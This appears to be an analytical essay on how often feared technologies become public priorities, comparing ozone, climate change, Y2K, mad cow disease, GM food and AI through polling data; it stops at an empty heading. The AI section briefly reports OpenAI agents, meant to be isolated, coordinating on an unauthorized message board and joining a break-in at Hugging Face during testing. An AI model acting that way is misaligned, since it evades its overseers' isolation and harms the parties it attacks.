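The ozone layer lies roughly 10 to 20 miles up and absorbs ultraviolet light, a major cause of skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and then passes it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine atom is left unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

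| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their paper |
| November 1974 | An environmental group petitions for a federal ban on CFC spray cans |
| June 1975 | Johnson Wax, a large maker of sprays, gives up CFCs, and Oregon bans CFC sprays |
| September 1976 | The National Academy of Sciences supports the theory but advises waiting before regulating |
| October 1976 | Two federal agencies propose a phase-out |
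| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC sprays |
| March 1985 | Governments agree on the Vienna Convention, a framework for protecting the ozone layer |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole |
| September 1987 | Governments agree on the Montreal Protocol, which sets limits on CFCs |
| 1996 | Industrial countries stop making CFCs for nearly all uses |

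The first warnings about ozone depletion included a specific forecast and a link to skin cancer. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) describes the petition that the Natural Resources Defense Council filed in November 1974. The petition drew on a Harvard study that predicted a 10% loss of ozone within 15 years if people kept using fluorocarbons at the same rate. By October 1975, according to Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (1975), legislators had held hearings and introduced bills, and the industry was funding its own research.

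Federal regulators moved more slowly. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned the environmental group down in July 1975 for lack of evidence, and a government task force put off its decision until the National Academy had reported. Even so, sales of spray cans fell sharply before any federal ban took effect.

Some companies also moved early. Johnson Wax, now SC Johnson, announced in a 1975 newspaper advertisement that its cans would carry a label saying they contained no CFCs. SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* says that the company's chemists replaced CFCs with propane and isobutane, which are among the cheapest gases available, and that the company saved millions of dollars. The company has reason to present its decision favorably, but the low price of the substitutes helps explain why others could follow.

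Sprays were an easy place to start cutting CFC releases. According to a Resources for the Future article on the timing of a phase-out, non-essential sprays such as deodorants and hair products accounted for over half of worldwide releases, while home refrigerators accounted for less than 1%. Governments could therefore cut releases roughly in half by making people switch to CFC-free versions of these sprays. CFCs gave sprays a steady pressure and a very fine mist without smell or stain, but few people would have fought to keep them.

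Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the British team published its findings on Antarctica. President Ronald Reagan asked the Senate to approve it that September (Reagan Library, 1985). The convention did not require cuts in CFC use, but the later Montreal Protocol did. The protocol at first aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and governments tightened it twice in the next five years. Industrial countries stopped producing CFCs in 1996 (Times Higher Education, *A warm weather warning*), 22 years after the first paper, and developing countries had until 2010.

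### What the public thought about ozone

Gallup's open question has no category for the ozone layer, and anyone who named it would have been counted under the environment, so we have no measure of its salience in any year. We have no good measure of concern in 1974, 1978 or 1987 either. Gallup's regular question on how much people worry about ozone damage began in May 1989, twenty months after the Montreal Protocol.

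By the early 1990s almost everyone had heard of ozone depletion. *The Hole Story* (1992), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites a poll that put the figure at 94%. The magazine thought politicians and activists were exaggerating the danger, so it had no motive to overstate public awareness, except perhaps to complain about it.

The table shows the share of Americans who told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about ozone damage and three other environmental problems.

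| Poll | Ozone layer | Global warming | Acid rain | Pollution of rivers and lakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | 51% | 35% | 41% | 72% |
| April 1990 | 43% | 30% | 34% | 64% |
| April 1991 | 49% | 35% | 34% | 67% |
| October 1997 | 33% | 24% | not asked | 56% |
| April 1999 | 44% | 34% | 29% | 61% |
| April 2000 | 49% | 40% | 34% | 66% |

Worry about the ozone layer was as high in 2000 as in 1991, although industrial countries had stopped making ozone-depleting gases in between. Perhaps people did not know about the ban, or knew that the damage would take decades to heal. Worry about the ozone layer also rose and fell largely in step with worry about the other problems in the table, and the three that Gallup asked about in 1997 all had their lowest readings that year. Most of the changes therefore seem to come from the public's general mood about the environment rather than from news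 about the ozone layer.

Bowman describes surveys by the polling firm Roper in which a majority would ban CFCs to protect the ozone layer even if refrigerators became more expensive. A bare majority would do so even if air conditioners cooled less well, but no majority supported a ban that raised utility bills. Bowman warns that most people had never thought about many of these choices, so the exact percentages mean little, but the order of support is plausible.

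The ocean scientist David Brooks wrote in *Wolf!*, an editorial from the time, that the ozone hole had become a favorite topic in airplanes and back yards while the public discounted its significance. He counted this among the hole's "insidious dangers". Astute readers, he said, had noticed that even pessimistic forecasts would give high latitudes only about as much ultraviolet light as people at the equator already lived with, and they wondered why there was so much concern. This was one scientist's impression, and half of Gallup's respondents said they worried a great deal. But a risk can be well known, and even frightening, without people expecting their government to put it first.

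### Ungar's comparison

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar spent much of the 1990s studying why the ozone hole had become a public concern and global warming had not. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992), he argued that scientists' warnings about warming drew little notice until the hot, dry summer of 1988 frightened Americans. Public interest faded once the drought was over. On this account, environmental warnings succeed when they can be tied to a dramatic real-world event, and Ungar thought the same was true of warnings about nuclear war.

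Ungar's later work, published in 1998 and 2000, examined what made ozone depletion different. The 2000 paper, *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, assumes that most people know very little science and explains why the public still gained some understanding of the problem. People could grasp it through images they already had, picturing a shield around the Earth with a hole that let in dangerous rays. The danger was also personal, because the rays caused skin cancer, and it gave people something to do and talk about in everyday life. New events also kept occurring. Global warming, by contrast, involved complicated and uncertain science, and it had no equally simple image or associated disease.

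Gallup's figures partly support the argument. Worry about the ozone layer was 16 points higher than worry about global warming in 1989 and 9 points higher in 2000. The other columns suggest that personal danger mattered more than the image. Acid rain is easy to picture from its name, yet it worried fewer people than the ozone layer did. Dirty rivers, which people swim in and drink from, worried many more people without any striking metaphor.

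There are two reasons not to take the argument further. Ungar's comparison covers understanding, worry and talk, and there is no evidence that ozone did better than warming on the open-ended question. Also, Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who expect climate change to threaten their own way of life has risen from 25% in 1997 to 45% now. If personal danger were enough to make an issue a priority, the share naming the environment should have grown as well.

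### Climate change in the United States

The share of Americans who name the environment as the country's most important problem has not grown since 2002. GFM Archives reported that 2% of Gallup's respondents named it in March 2002. In an experiment by Yeager and colleagues in September 2009, about 1% named it, while 49% named the economy or unemployment. Gallup (2025) reported 1% to 2% from December 2024 to March 2025. According to Gallup, the share was under 0.5% in March 2026 and 1% in every month from April to September. Since the category also covers pollution, the share naming climate change alone is probably smaller.

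Some Americans have long expected this to change. When Gallup asked what the most important problem would be in 25 years, the environment came first in both 2000 (14%) and 2001 (11%). Those 25 years have now passed, and 1% name the environment as the most important problem. The climate has warmed as scientists predicted, but public concern has not risen as those respondents expected. Forecasters should keep this in mind when a survey shows that people expect a risk to become a great problem later.

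Concern about climate change, by contrast, is near its record. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 44% worried a great deal about it, compared with 25% in 2011 and the record of 46% in 2020. Weather has some effect. Gallup found that worry was at least five points higher than the year before in each of the three years when a solid majority had noticed an unusually warm winter. But the share of Americans who picked climate change as one of their top three issues from a Research!America list fell from 28.1% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2026, while Gallup's measure of worry rose five points. The size of that fall is uncertain because the list may have changed, since the share picking "political conflict" fell from 27.2% in 2024 to zero.

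The overall average has stayed steady while Democrats and Republicans have moved apart. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and in 2026 the Republican figure reached a new low of 6%. In 2001 a majority in both parties thought human activity was the main cause of warming. Now 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans think so. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports on a Pew survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. It says the gap has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years that Pew has asked the question.

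In the same Gallup poll, 38% of Republicans worried a great deal about polluted drinking water (Miami Herald, 2026), so they are not indifferent to the environment in general. Climate change in particular has become a partisan issue, which limits how high it can rise as a public priority, just as disagreement between the parties limited the priority given to COVID-19 in its later waves. Still, this split cannot be the main reason that only 1% of the public named the environment. If even one Democrat in ten had named it, the national figure would be around 3%. Most of the Democrats who worry a great deal about climate change evidently name something else.

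Some Democrats may have given up on a solution to climate change. In the Pew survey, 69% of them thought that the United States and other countries would not do enough, 18 points more than four years earlier. Fiske considered whether a similar sense of helplessness explained why people who feared nuclear war did so little about it. But nobody seems to have tested whether pessimists are less likely than optimists to name climate change as a priority.

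### Higher peaks in Britain

In Britain the environment has been a leading issue at least twice. The polling company Ipsos asks people an open question about the most important issue facing the country, then asks what other important issues they see, and adds the answers together. The totals for the environment, pollution and climate change have changed as follows.

| Poll | Environment | Conditions at the time |
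|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 35% | A month after the Green Party won about 15% of the British vote for the European Parliament |
| July 2021 | 16% | |
| August 2021 | 32% | The United Nations climate panel published a major report |
| October 2021 | 24% | |
| November 5–11, 2021 | 40% | End of the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow |
| July 2023 | 12% | |
| Late summer 2023 | 25% | Record heat, with wildfires on Greek islands |

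Public concern about climate change and pollution reached 40% in 2021, the highest figure since Ipsos began recording the issue in October 1988 (Ipsos, 2021). Concern rose by 16 points in a single month twice that year. Ipsos' *Public concern about climate change and pollution doubles to a near-record level* (2021) describes the first jump, in August. Each rise faded quickly. Half of the August gain was gone by October 2021, and by July 2023 the figure was below a third of its peak, according to The Independent's *Public concern over climate change jumps sharply amid summer of record heat*.

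Part of the gap with the United States comes from the second question, which nearly doubles the score. Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index November 2021* (2021) shows that 21% named the environment first and 40% named it at all. But 21% is still about ten times any of the American readings above, and the work of Jennings and Wlezien suggests that asking about an "issue" rather than a "problem" makes too little difference to explain this. Answers to a question with a list of issues also suggest a sudden change. YouGov's *Prior to 2018, the environment was an important issue to few* reports that the share of Britons who put the environment among their top three issues rarely passed 10% before 2018 and reached 40% during the Glasgow conference.

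The record is most likely explained by Britain's role as host. The conference led the news for two weeks, the prime minister was asking other countries to do more, and the main parties had all accepted a legal target for cutting emissions. American presidents have also attended such conferences, but roughly half the country's voters then heard from their own party that the subject was exaggerated. Climate change can therefore rise quickly and far as a public priority in a rich country that has had no disaster of its own, but so far it has always fallen back within months.

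### Acting before the public puts a risk first

The ozone case shows that governments can restrict a dangerous technology even when very few people call it the country's main problem. They did so with the American ban on CFC sprays in 1978 and again with the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Shoppers had already turned away from spray cans, Congress had held hearings, and nearly everyone would soon know about the ozone hole, but governments did not need voters to rank ozone above inflation or the Soviet Union before acting.

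Two scientists who worked on ozone depletion explain the speed of the response differently. Robert Watson, in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, credits powerful new science and doubts that any other issue will see such a change in global policy. Susan Solomon stresses that people understood the message about skin cancer. Both points are fair, but scientists may be inclined to overrate evidence and clear explanation. In 1976, for example, the National Academy confirmed the theory of ozone depletion but still advised waiting.

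Cost probably mattered more. A handful of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, the least necessary products caused the largest share of the releases, and the first substitutes were cheaper than the gases they replaced. The 1978 ban also gave American industry a reason to want the same limits on its foreign competitors. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favor of international controls. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from nearly all economic activity, and for decades the alternatives to coal and oil were more expensive. Roper's respondents had made much the same distinction when they accepted a more expensive refrigerator but not a higher utility bill. With one success and one comparison, nobody can be sure how much each difference mattered. AIDS fits the same pattern, though. Congress multiplied research funding for a disease that never passed 3% on the open question,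 and the increase cost most voters too little to notice.

Low salience also makes it easier for a government to undo what an earlier one did. According to Gallup, the Obama and Biden administrations took strong steps against climate change, and the Trump administration has reversed much of that work. Throughout, one or two percent of Americans considered the environment a top problem. The ozone rules could also have been reversed. In 1992 *Reason* was already accusing Senator Al Gore and his allies of inventing a crisis to push President Bush into signing a climate treaty. But administrations of both parties had made the rules, and by the time the argument became partisan, manufacturers had switched to other gases and had little to gain from going back.

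## Technologies that caused worry and never became a priority

New dangers such as terrorism, COVID-19 and nuclear war come easily to mind because a large share of the public once ranked them as the top concern. Dangers that worried people for a few years and then dropped out of the news are harder to remember, so lists of past scares tend to leave them out. A forecaster who works from such a list will overestimate how often a new risk becomes a public priority.

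A better list needs a rule for choosing cases regardless of how they turned out. One workable rule is to include a danger if news organizations covered it prominently and if, in at least one national poll, a third or more of respondents said they worried about it, expected major problems from it or wanted the government to restrict it. The rule doesn't count how many people named the danger in answer to an open question. The one-third threshold is arbitrary, and a half or a quarter would produce a somewhat different list.

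### Gallup's technology category

In 2001, Gallup already had a category for "Advancement of computers/technology" when it asked people to name the country's top problem. In the seven polls Gillespie compiled from May to November of that year, the category drew under 0.5% in July and in early September, and no mentions in the other five. If each poll had about 1,000 interviews, at most about ten of 7,000 people named technology. Gillespie's table had no line for genetically modified food, privacy or cyberattacks.

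The category had hardly moved by 2018. In seven Gallup polls ending around May of that year, it ranged from no mentions to 1%. That March, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. The category reached 1% in two polls the winter before that news and was below 0.5% in the polls after it.

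These tables have long gaps, including all the years from 2019 to 2022, so they could have missed a short rise. The category was still at 1% or less in the seven polls up to April 2024 that Gallup (2024) published, and in 2026, though by then it could include answers about AI. A record like this is only modest evidence about the future, because terrorism had no mentions until the attacks of September 2001.

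### The Year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have read "00" as 1900 in January 2000. Engineers feared that banks, power plants and air traffic control would fail on the same night. Gallup surveyed Americans about the bug, often called Y2K, three times.

| Poll | Had heard "a great deal" about it | Expected major problems | Thought banking or accounting systems were likely to fail | Were confident the federal government would be ready |
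|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 39% | 34% | 63% | 68% |
| March 1999 | 56% | 21% | 55% | 73% |
| August 1999 | 64% | 11% | 48% | 81% |

The share expecting major problems fell by two-thirds in less than nine months, while the share who had heard a great deal about the bug rose by 25 points. The most likely reason worry fell despite the publicity is that much of the news was about repairs. A special Senate committee tracking the repairs reported that the most critical sectors had made significant progress that year. The bug stayed important while becoming less of a problem, as pollution had in the 1970s.

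Some people still took precautions. In August, 25% told Gallup they would withdraw cash before the new year, and 10% said they would take all their money out of the bank. By December 1999, only 5% expected major problems, according to an Associated Press survey that YouGov cites. After the date passed, CBS News found that 1% of Americans had experienced any problem and about a quarter had stocked up on food or water.

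Gallup's report on the three surveys doesn't give results for the open question, so the salience of the Y2K bug has to be inferred. Concern was highest in the December 1998 poll, when 34% expected major problems but only 4% expected a total economic breakdown. A larger share of Americans worry a great deal about climate change, yet only about 1% name it on the open question. The Y2K bug is unlikely to have passed 10% at any point, and very unlikely to have been above 10% by the summer of 1999.

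Opinion about whether the worry had been justified changed later. When engineers fix a problem in time, people can come to think there was never any danger. In January 2000, 63% told CBS News that there was little trouble because of the time and effort spent on repairs, and 32% said that the problem had not been serious to begin with. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to look back, 57% said people had been too concerned and 4% said they had not been concerned enough.

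### Nanotechnology, privacy, cyberattacks and social media

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a meter. In the early 2000s, its promoters feared it would meet the same opposition as genetically modified food. The table lists it with three other technologies that each drew years of news coverage.

| Technology | Answers to direct questions | Main events | What governments did |
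|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Peter Hart Research, 2008: about half of Americans had heard nothing about it | About 100 Germans fell ill in 2006 after using "Magic Nano", a household spray that turned out to contain no nanoparticles | The European Union (EU) required labels on cosmetics containing nanomaterials |
| Online privacy and data breaches | Pew Research Center, 2019: 79% were concerned about how companies used their data | Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance (2013), the theft of 147 million people's records from the credit bureau Equifax (2017), Cambridge Analytica (2018) | The EU and California passed broad privacy laws. Congress debated several and had passed none by the end of 2024 |
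| Cyberattacks | Gallup, 2021: 82% called cyberterrorism a critical threat | An attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline and left filling stations in the southeastern United States without gasoline (2021) | A 2022 law required operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks |
| Social media harms to children | Pew, 2023: 81% wanted platforms to get parents' consent before minors could open accounts | Internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, made public (2021), and a warning from the US surgeon general (2023) | Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts. The US Senate passed a child safety bill by 91 to 3 in 2024, and the House never voted on it |

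Nanotechnology does not meet this section's criterion, because a third of the public is unlikely to have been worried about it when half had never heard of it. The one incident that looked like a disaster did not involve nanoparticles. Nanotechnology is one of many technologies that worried specialists but not the wider public.

The other three pass the rule easily, but few respondents named them in answer to the open question. Answers about hacking or stolen data would most naturally have gone into the technology category, which drew 1% or less. Gallup's coders might instead have put them under crime or national security, which each drew between 2% and 4% in the polls up to May 2018, but those categories also include street crime and military threats. Answers about children and social media could have gone under "Children's behavior/Way they are raised" in the same polls or "Children's needs"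 in the 2024 table, neither of which exceeded 1%.

Worry about these harms is real. In a 2014 Gallup poll, 69% of respondents worried at least occasionally about hackers stealing their card details, more than worried about any other crime on the list. But a stolen card number usually means a phone call to the bank and a new card. People can worry often about a nuisance like that and still name inflation when an interviewer asks about the country's problems. The pipeline attack disrupted daily life, but only in part of the country and for about a week.

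### Mad cow disease in Britain

Two British food scares in the 1990s came closer to becoming priorities. Both arose from new ways of producing food, and the polling company MORI (now Ipsos) eventually gave each its own category in its monthly index. Like the later Ipsos figures on climate change, the index also counts the other important issues that people named, so its figures are higher than Gallup's would be.

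Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) destroys the brains of cattle. Veterinary officials identified it in late 1986. Cattle caught it from feed that contained the remains of other animals, and the British government banned such feed in July 1988, according to *BSE and CJD* (1996), a report by Parliament's science office, POST. On March 20, 1996, ministers announced that BSE had probably infected people and caused a new form of the fatal brain disease CJD. The EU banned British beef exports a week later, and *Worldwide Ban on British Beef* (Maclean's, 1996) compared London's main meat market to a scene from a Stephen King story.

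Many people stopped eating beef. A junior minister told Parliament that consumption in the four weeks to April 7 was 20% lower than a year earlier. It was 26% lower in the four weeks to May 5, 27% lower in early June and 24% lower at the end of June, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of debates. Cooper reported a poll for the BBC program *Watchdog* in which more than half of respondents were very or fairly concerned about BSE.

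Far fewer people named BSE as an important national issue. The highest known figure is 8%, in MORI's *Political Attitudes in Great Britain, September 1996* (1996), where 3% named it the most important.

| Poll | Named BSE | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| MORI, July 1996 | 5% | Four months after the announcement |
| MORI, August 1996 | 3% | |
| MORI, September 1996 | 8% | The government had just suspended a cull that it had promised the EU |
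| MORI, October 1996 | 3% | |
| MORI, November 1996 | 2% | |
| MORI, September 1997 | under 0.5% | |
| MORI, January 1998 | 3% | A month after a ban on selling beef on the bone |
| MORI, May 1998 | 1% | |

These readings start four months after the announcement, so the true peak may have come in the spring and may have passed 10%. Beef consumption gives a rough check. It was about as depressed in June as in April and May, yet in late July only 5% named the disease. If the share naming the disease had followed beef consumption, it would not have been much higher in the spring, though news coverage was surely heaviest in March and April.

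The September rise lasted about a month. Small later rises also followed government decisions more closely than news about patients, which suggests that many people who named BSE were thinking about ministers, farmers and the quarrel with Europe. A simpler explanation for the low figures may be that people who gave up beef had dealt with most of the danger they could control, and so had less reason to ask the government to put BSE first.

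### Genetically modified food in Britain

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered, for instance to help the plants survive a weedkiller. British shops had sold some GM food with little controversy since 1996. GM food became a party political issue in the first ten days of February 1999 and major news on February 11 and 12, according to POST's timeline. Newspapers reported that about twenty scientists had backed Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had said GM potatoes harmed rats.

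MORI interviewed people on February 19–22, about a week later. Its index had no category for GM food until the summer, so the early readings have to come from the catch-all category.

| Poll | GM food | BSE | All "other" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORI, February 1999 | no category | 3% | 12% |
| MORI, March 1999 | no category | 1% | 9% |
| MORI, April 1999 | no category | under 0.5% | 9% |
| MORI, May 1999 | no category | under 0.5% | 10% |
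| MORI, July 1999 | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| MORI, October 1999 | 1% | 4% | 10% |

Even at the height of the coverage, the share of people naming GM food cannot have been far above 12%, and it was probably a few percent at most. MORI's category for unlisted issues stood at 9% or 10% in the next three months, so an unusual topic would have added about two or three points to it in February. By April the war in Kosovo had pushed defense and foreign affairs to 28%, which left less room for food. When MORI listed GM food separately, about ten people in a sample of 1,006 named it, and fewer than 0.5% put it first.

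The prime minister's mail is another measure of public concern, and it does not depend on a pollster's categories. His office received 100,000 items from the public in the six months to early March 1999, a period that included the first weeks of the scare. About 2,400 concerned food safety and biotechnology, and about 100 of those, roughly one in a thousand of all items, mentioned genetic modification (Hansard, 1999).

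Prompted questions gave a very different impression. The Independent reported a MORI poll in which 57% were concerned about GM food. It also reported a private MORI poll for ministers, in which only 1% thought GM food was good for society and 35% trusted the government to make decisions about biotechnology. Just Food reported a survey by the market researcher Mintel in which almost a third agreed that "you can't trust what the government says on GM foods". BSE had probably made people less willing to accept official reassurance.

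Worry about GM food then fell slowly. According to Just Food, Mintel found that 50% worried about it in 1999 and 36% after the outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001. Opposition also varied between surveys. In MORI's *Continuing Opposition To GM Foods* (2003), 56% opposed it and 14% supported it. In MORI's *GM Food*, a survey taken after an official public debate that year, 36% opposed it and 13% supported it. Most of the difference in opposition came from people who neither supported nor opposed it, who made up 25% of the first survey and 39% of the second. Many people evidently did not have firm opinions. In *Britons Show Distaste for Biotech Foods*, Mika similarly concluded from Gallup's polling in the United States, Canada and Britain that most people were not following the news about GM food closely.

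Policy changed substantially despite the 1% figure. British supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own-brand products in 1999. The EU approved no new GM crops for about five years, and the United States took it to the World Trade Organization over the delay. In 2003 the European Parliament voted for strict labels to end the freeze, according to a news report reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. The British government held off growing GM crops commercially until it had run field trials, scientific reviews and the public debate (The Independent, 2003). As with ozone, retailers and regulators could act without a majority of voters ranking the issue first, and the change cost most voters little because non-GM soya and maize were only slightly more expensive.

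### What leaving these cases out does to a base rate

Suppose a forecaster lists five dangers from memory: terrorism, COVID-19, nuclear war, AIDS and climate change. Only the first three passed 10% on Gallup's open question, so the base rate from this list is 60%.

Six of the cases above satisfy the admission rule: the Year 2000 bug, online privacy, cyberattacks, social media harms to children, BSE and GM food. None has a known reading above 10%. Adding them to the original five lowers the base rate from 60% (three of five) to 27% (three of eleven).

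Disputes about single cases don't change the result much. If BSE did pass 10% in the spring of 1996, the rate is four in eleven, or 36%. If the rule required half the public to be worried instead of a third, AIDS and the Year 2000 bug would drop out and the rate would be three in nine, or 33%. Ebola also meets the original rule but never passed 10%, and adding it gives three in twelve, or 25%. But with so few cases, the rate is uncertain. Even if the eleven were a random sample of all such dangers, which they are not, they would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 61%.

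The rule has its own bias because it includes only dangers that pollsters asked about, and pollsters often wait until newsrooms are interested, as they did with AIDS. Dangers that got little coverage are therefore missing, and most of them presumably stayed near zero. Including them would lower the rate further, but the rate would then measure how often any risk becomes a priority, rather than how often a widely feared one does.

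## Artificial intelligence, 2022 to 2026

Gallup most likely counts answers about AI in "Advancement of computers/technology", the category that stayed at 1% or less through the Cambridge Analytica scandal. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By October 2026, OpenAI's systems had broken into another company's computers and had solved or advanced hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Large majorities of Americans wanted safety rules for AI and did not want AI data centers near their homes. Yet the category had not passed 1% in any of the readings below.

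### Gallup's readings

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In seven Gallup polls ending in April 2024, the technology category was at 1% or less. Neither ChatGPT nor the statement caused a lasting rise, though either could have caused a brief one that had faded by then. Mentions of the war with Iran, for example, halved in two months.

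The table shows Gallup's published monthly readings since October 2025, with some of the main AI events of 2026. None of these polls had a separate category for AI.

| Gallup poll | Technology category | Events |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2025 | under 0.5% in both | |
| December 2025 | 1% | |
| January to March 2026 | under 0.5% in all three | |
| April 2026 | 1% | |
| May to July 2026 | under 0.5% in all three | In July, OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
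| August 2026 | 1% | METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, publishes its investigation of the break-in |
| September 2026 | 1% | Cyberattacks by people using AI agents begin to rise |
| October 1–19, 2026 | 1% | On October 6, OpenAI posts solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems |

The last three polls look like a small rise, because the category had never been at 1% for two months in a row before August. Five of the thirteen polls gave 1%. If those five had been spread at random, the last three would all have given 1% about one time in 29. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a rise, because anyone looking for a pattern would have accepted several others too.

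Because the published figures are rounded, it is unclear how large the rise was, or whether there was one. The average could have been between about 0.1% and 0.7% from October 2025 to July 2026, and between 0.5% and 1.5% from August to October. The figures are therefore consistent with a rise of more than a point or with no rise at all. Only July has a more exact figure, three weighted mentions among 1,200 people, or 0.25%. The August figure could have been as low as 0.5%, so the increase from July to August may have been as small as two or three people in every thousand.

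### Which events moved the reading

The break-in at Hugging Face is the only event on the list that came just before a visible change. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This was close to the kind of incident that people who worry about losing control of AI had been predicting.

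The break-in moved the Gallup reading by about a point at most, if at all. That is unsurprising, because nobody was hurt, few people outside the software industry deal with the company affected, and daily life went on as before. Publicity about the investigation may have mattered as much as the break-in, and monthly readings cannot separate the two effects.

The mathematics results astonished many mathematicians but had no visible effect on Gallup's October poll, although OpenAI posted them on the sixth day of interviewing, with thirteen days remaining. Gallup asks about problems facing the country, and for most people a proof is not a problem. To name a danger that might follow from it, such as the loss of skilled jobs, they would have to make the connection themselves, and few people do that in a telephone interview.

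The polls published so far cannot show whether the cyberattacks affected public opinion. Gallup finished its October interviews before California sued OpenAI over the break-in, on November 16, and before two government statements on the attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September, and the FBI warned on December 5 that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October.

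Disputes over data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are harder to date because they have occurred in many towns at different times. No single month stands out as the time when they should have affected a national poll.

The general mood of the country has not followed the news about AI either. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research center NORC, has long asked whether the country is heading in the right direction. In a poll that began the day after ChatGPT's release, 71% said it was heading in the wrong direction, and in late September 2026, 73% did. The figure had moved between 44% and 85% in the five and a half years before, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so a small effect would not be visible. But if people blamed AI for the state of the country, the figure ought to show some effect.

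### Blue Rose Research's ranking

One survey found a rise in the importance of AI before Gallup's category showed any. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests how much political messages help Democrats, reported the rise in a set of slides from the spring of 2026, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

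The firm did not publish the wording, sample or dates for this ranking, or the size of AI's rise. It put the questions on the next slide to 8,559 people in online panels on January 22–25, 2026, and the ranking probably dates from about the same time. An issue that starts near the bottom of a list can rise a long way without passing many others. AI rose more than any other issue, but only ten issues ranked below it, even though respondents were offered AI as an option.

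In the same survey, a much larger share, 57%, thought AI was advancing too fast, while 26% thought the pace was right and 2% thought it was too slow. 69% thought AI would be mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans, while 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. In a later survey of 6,594 people on March 11, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

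The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes new restrictions on technology companies, criticized the slides in *Polling as Propaganda*. It makes several objections, some stronger than others.

ITIF's best objection is to poll questions that pose false choices. Blue Rose asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting" what technology companies can earn, or encouraging those companies to innovate, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Of those polled, 58% chose the workers and 20% the companies. ITIF points out that this wording assumes workers can gain only if companies lose. The wording also makes the second answer unpleasant to give, so the 58% is weak evidence of what people want from AI policy.

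ITIF argues less convincingly that loaded language about a "rigged" economy primed respondents before they gave their views. The language it quotes comes mainly from the firm's summary for readers, and nothing in the slides suggests that respondents saw it. A December 2025 survey did ask people to choose between two statements, that things in America "are rigged for the elite" and that they "are mostly fair for everyone", and 64% chose the first and 26% the second. The wording is colorful, but respondents could easily have picked the other statement.

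A third complaint is that the firm emphasized the 69% who expected superintelligent AI to be harmful and buried a more balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. Both results are on the same slide, under a title that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF could have made a stronger point by comparing the 44% with the answers to a third question on that slide, about AI's long-term impact on society. Only 18% were optimistic on that question, while 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. Because two similar questions produced such different levels of optimism, neither figure should be treated as the public's real view.

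The slides contain another odd result that ITIF did not mention. They show that 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned about job loss for any reason over the same period. The first figure should be no higher than the second, since anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. If all 6,594 people answered both questions, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Apparently the mention of AI made some people report more worry, so the other figures on job losses from AI may also be too high.

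The last slides describe the firm's purpose. They summarize tests of more than a thousand political videos and report that messages about AI with a populist tone raise support for Democrats more than messages on other topics do. One example includes the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. This is a good reason to distrust the firm's choice of questions, but a weaker reason to distrust the ranking, which ITIF did not discuss. A firm that wanted to exaggerate how much voters care about AI would be unlikely to publish a list with AI in 29th place.

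### Polls during the midterm campaign

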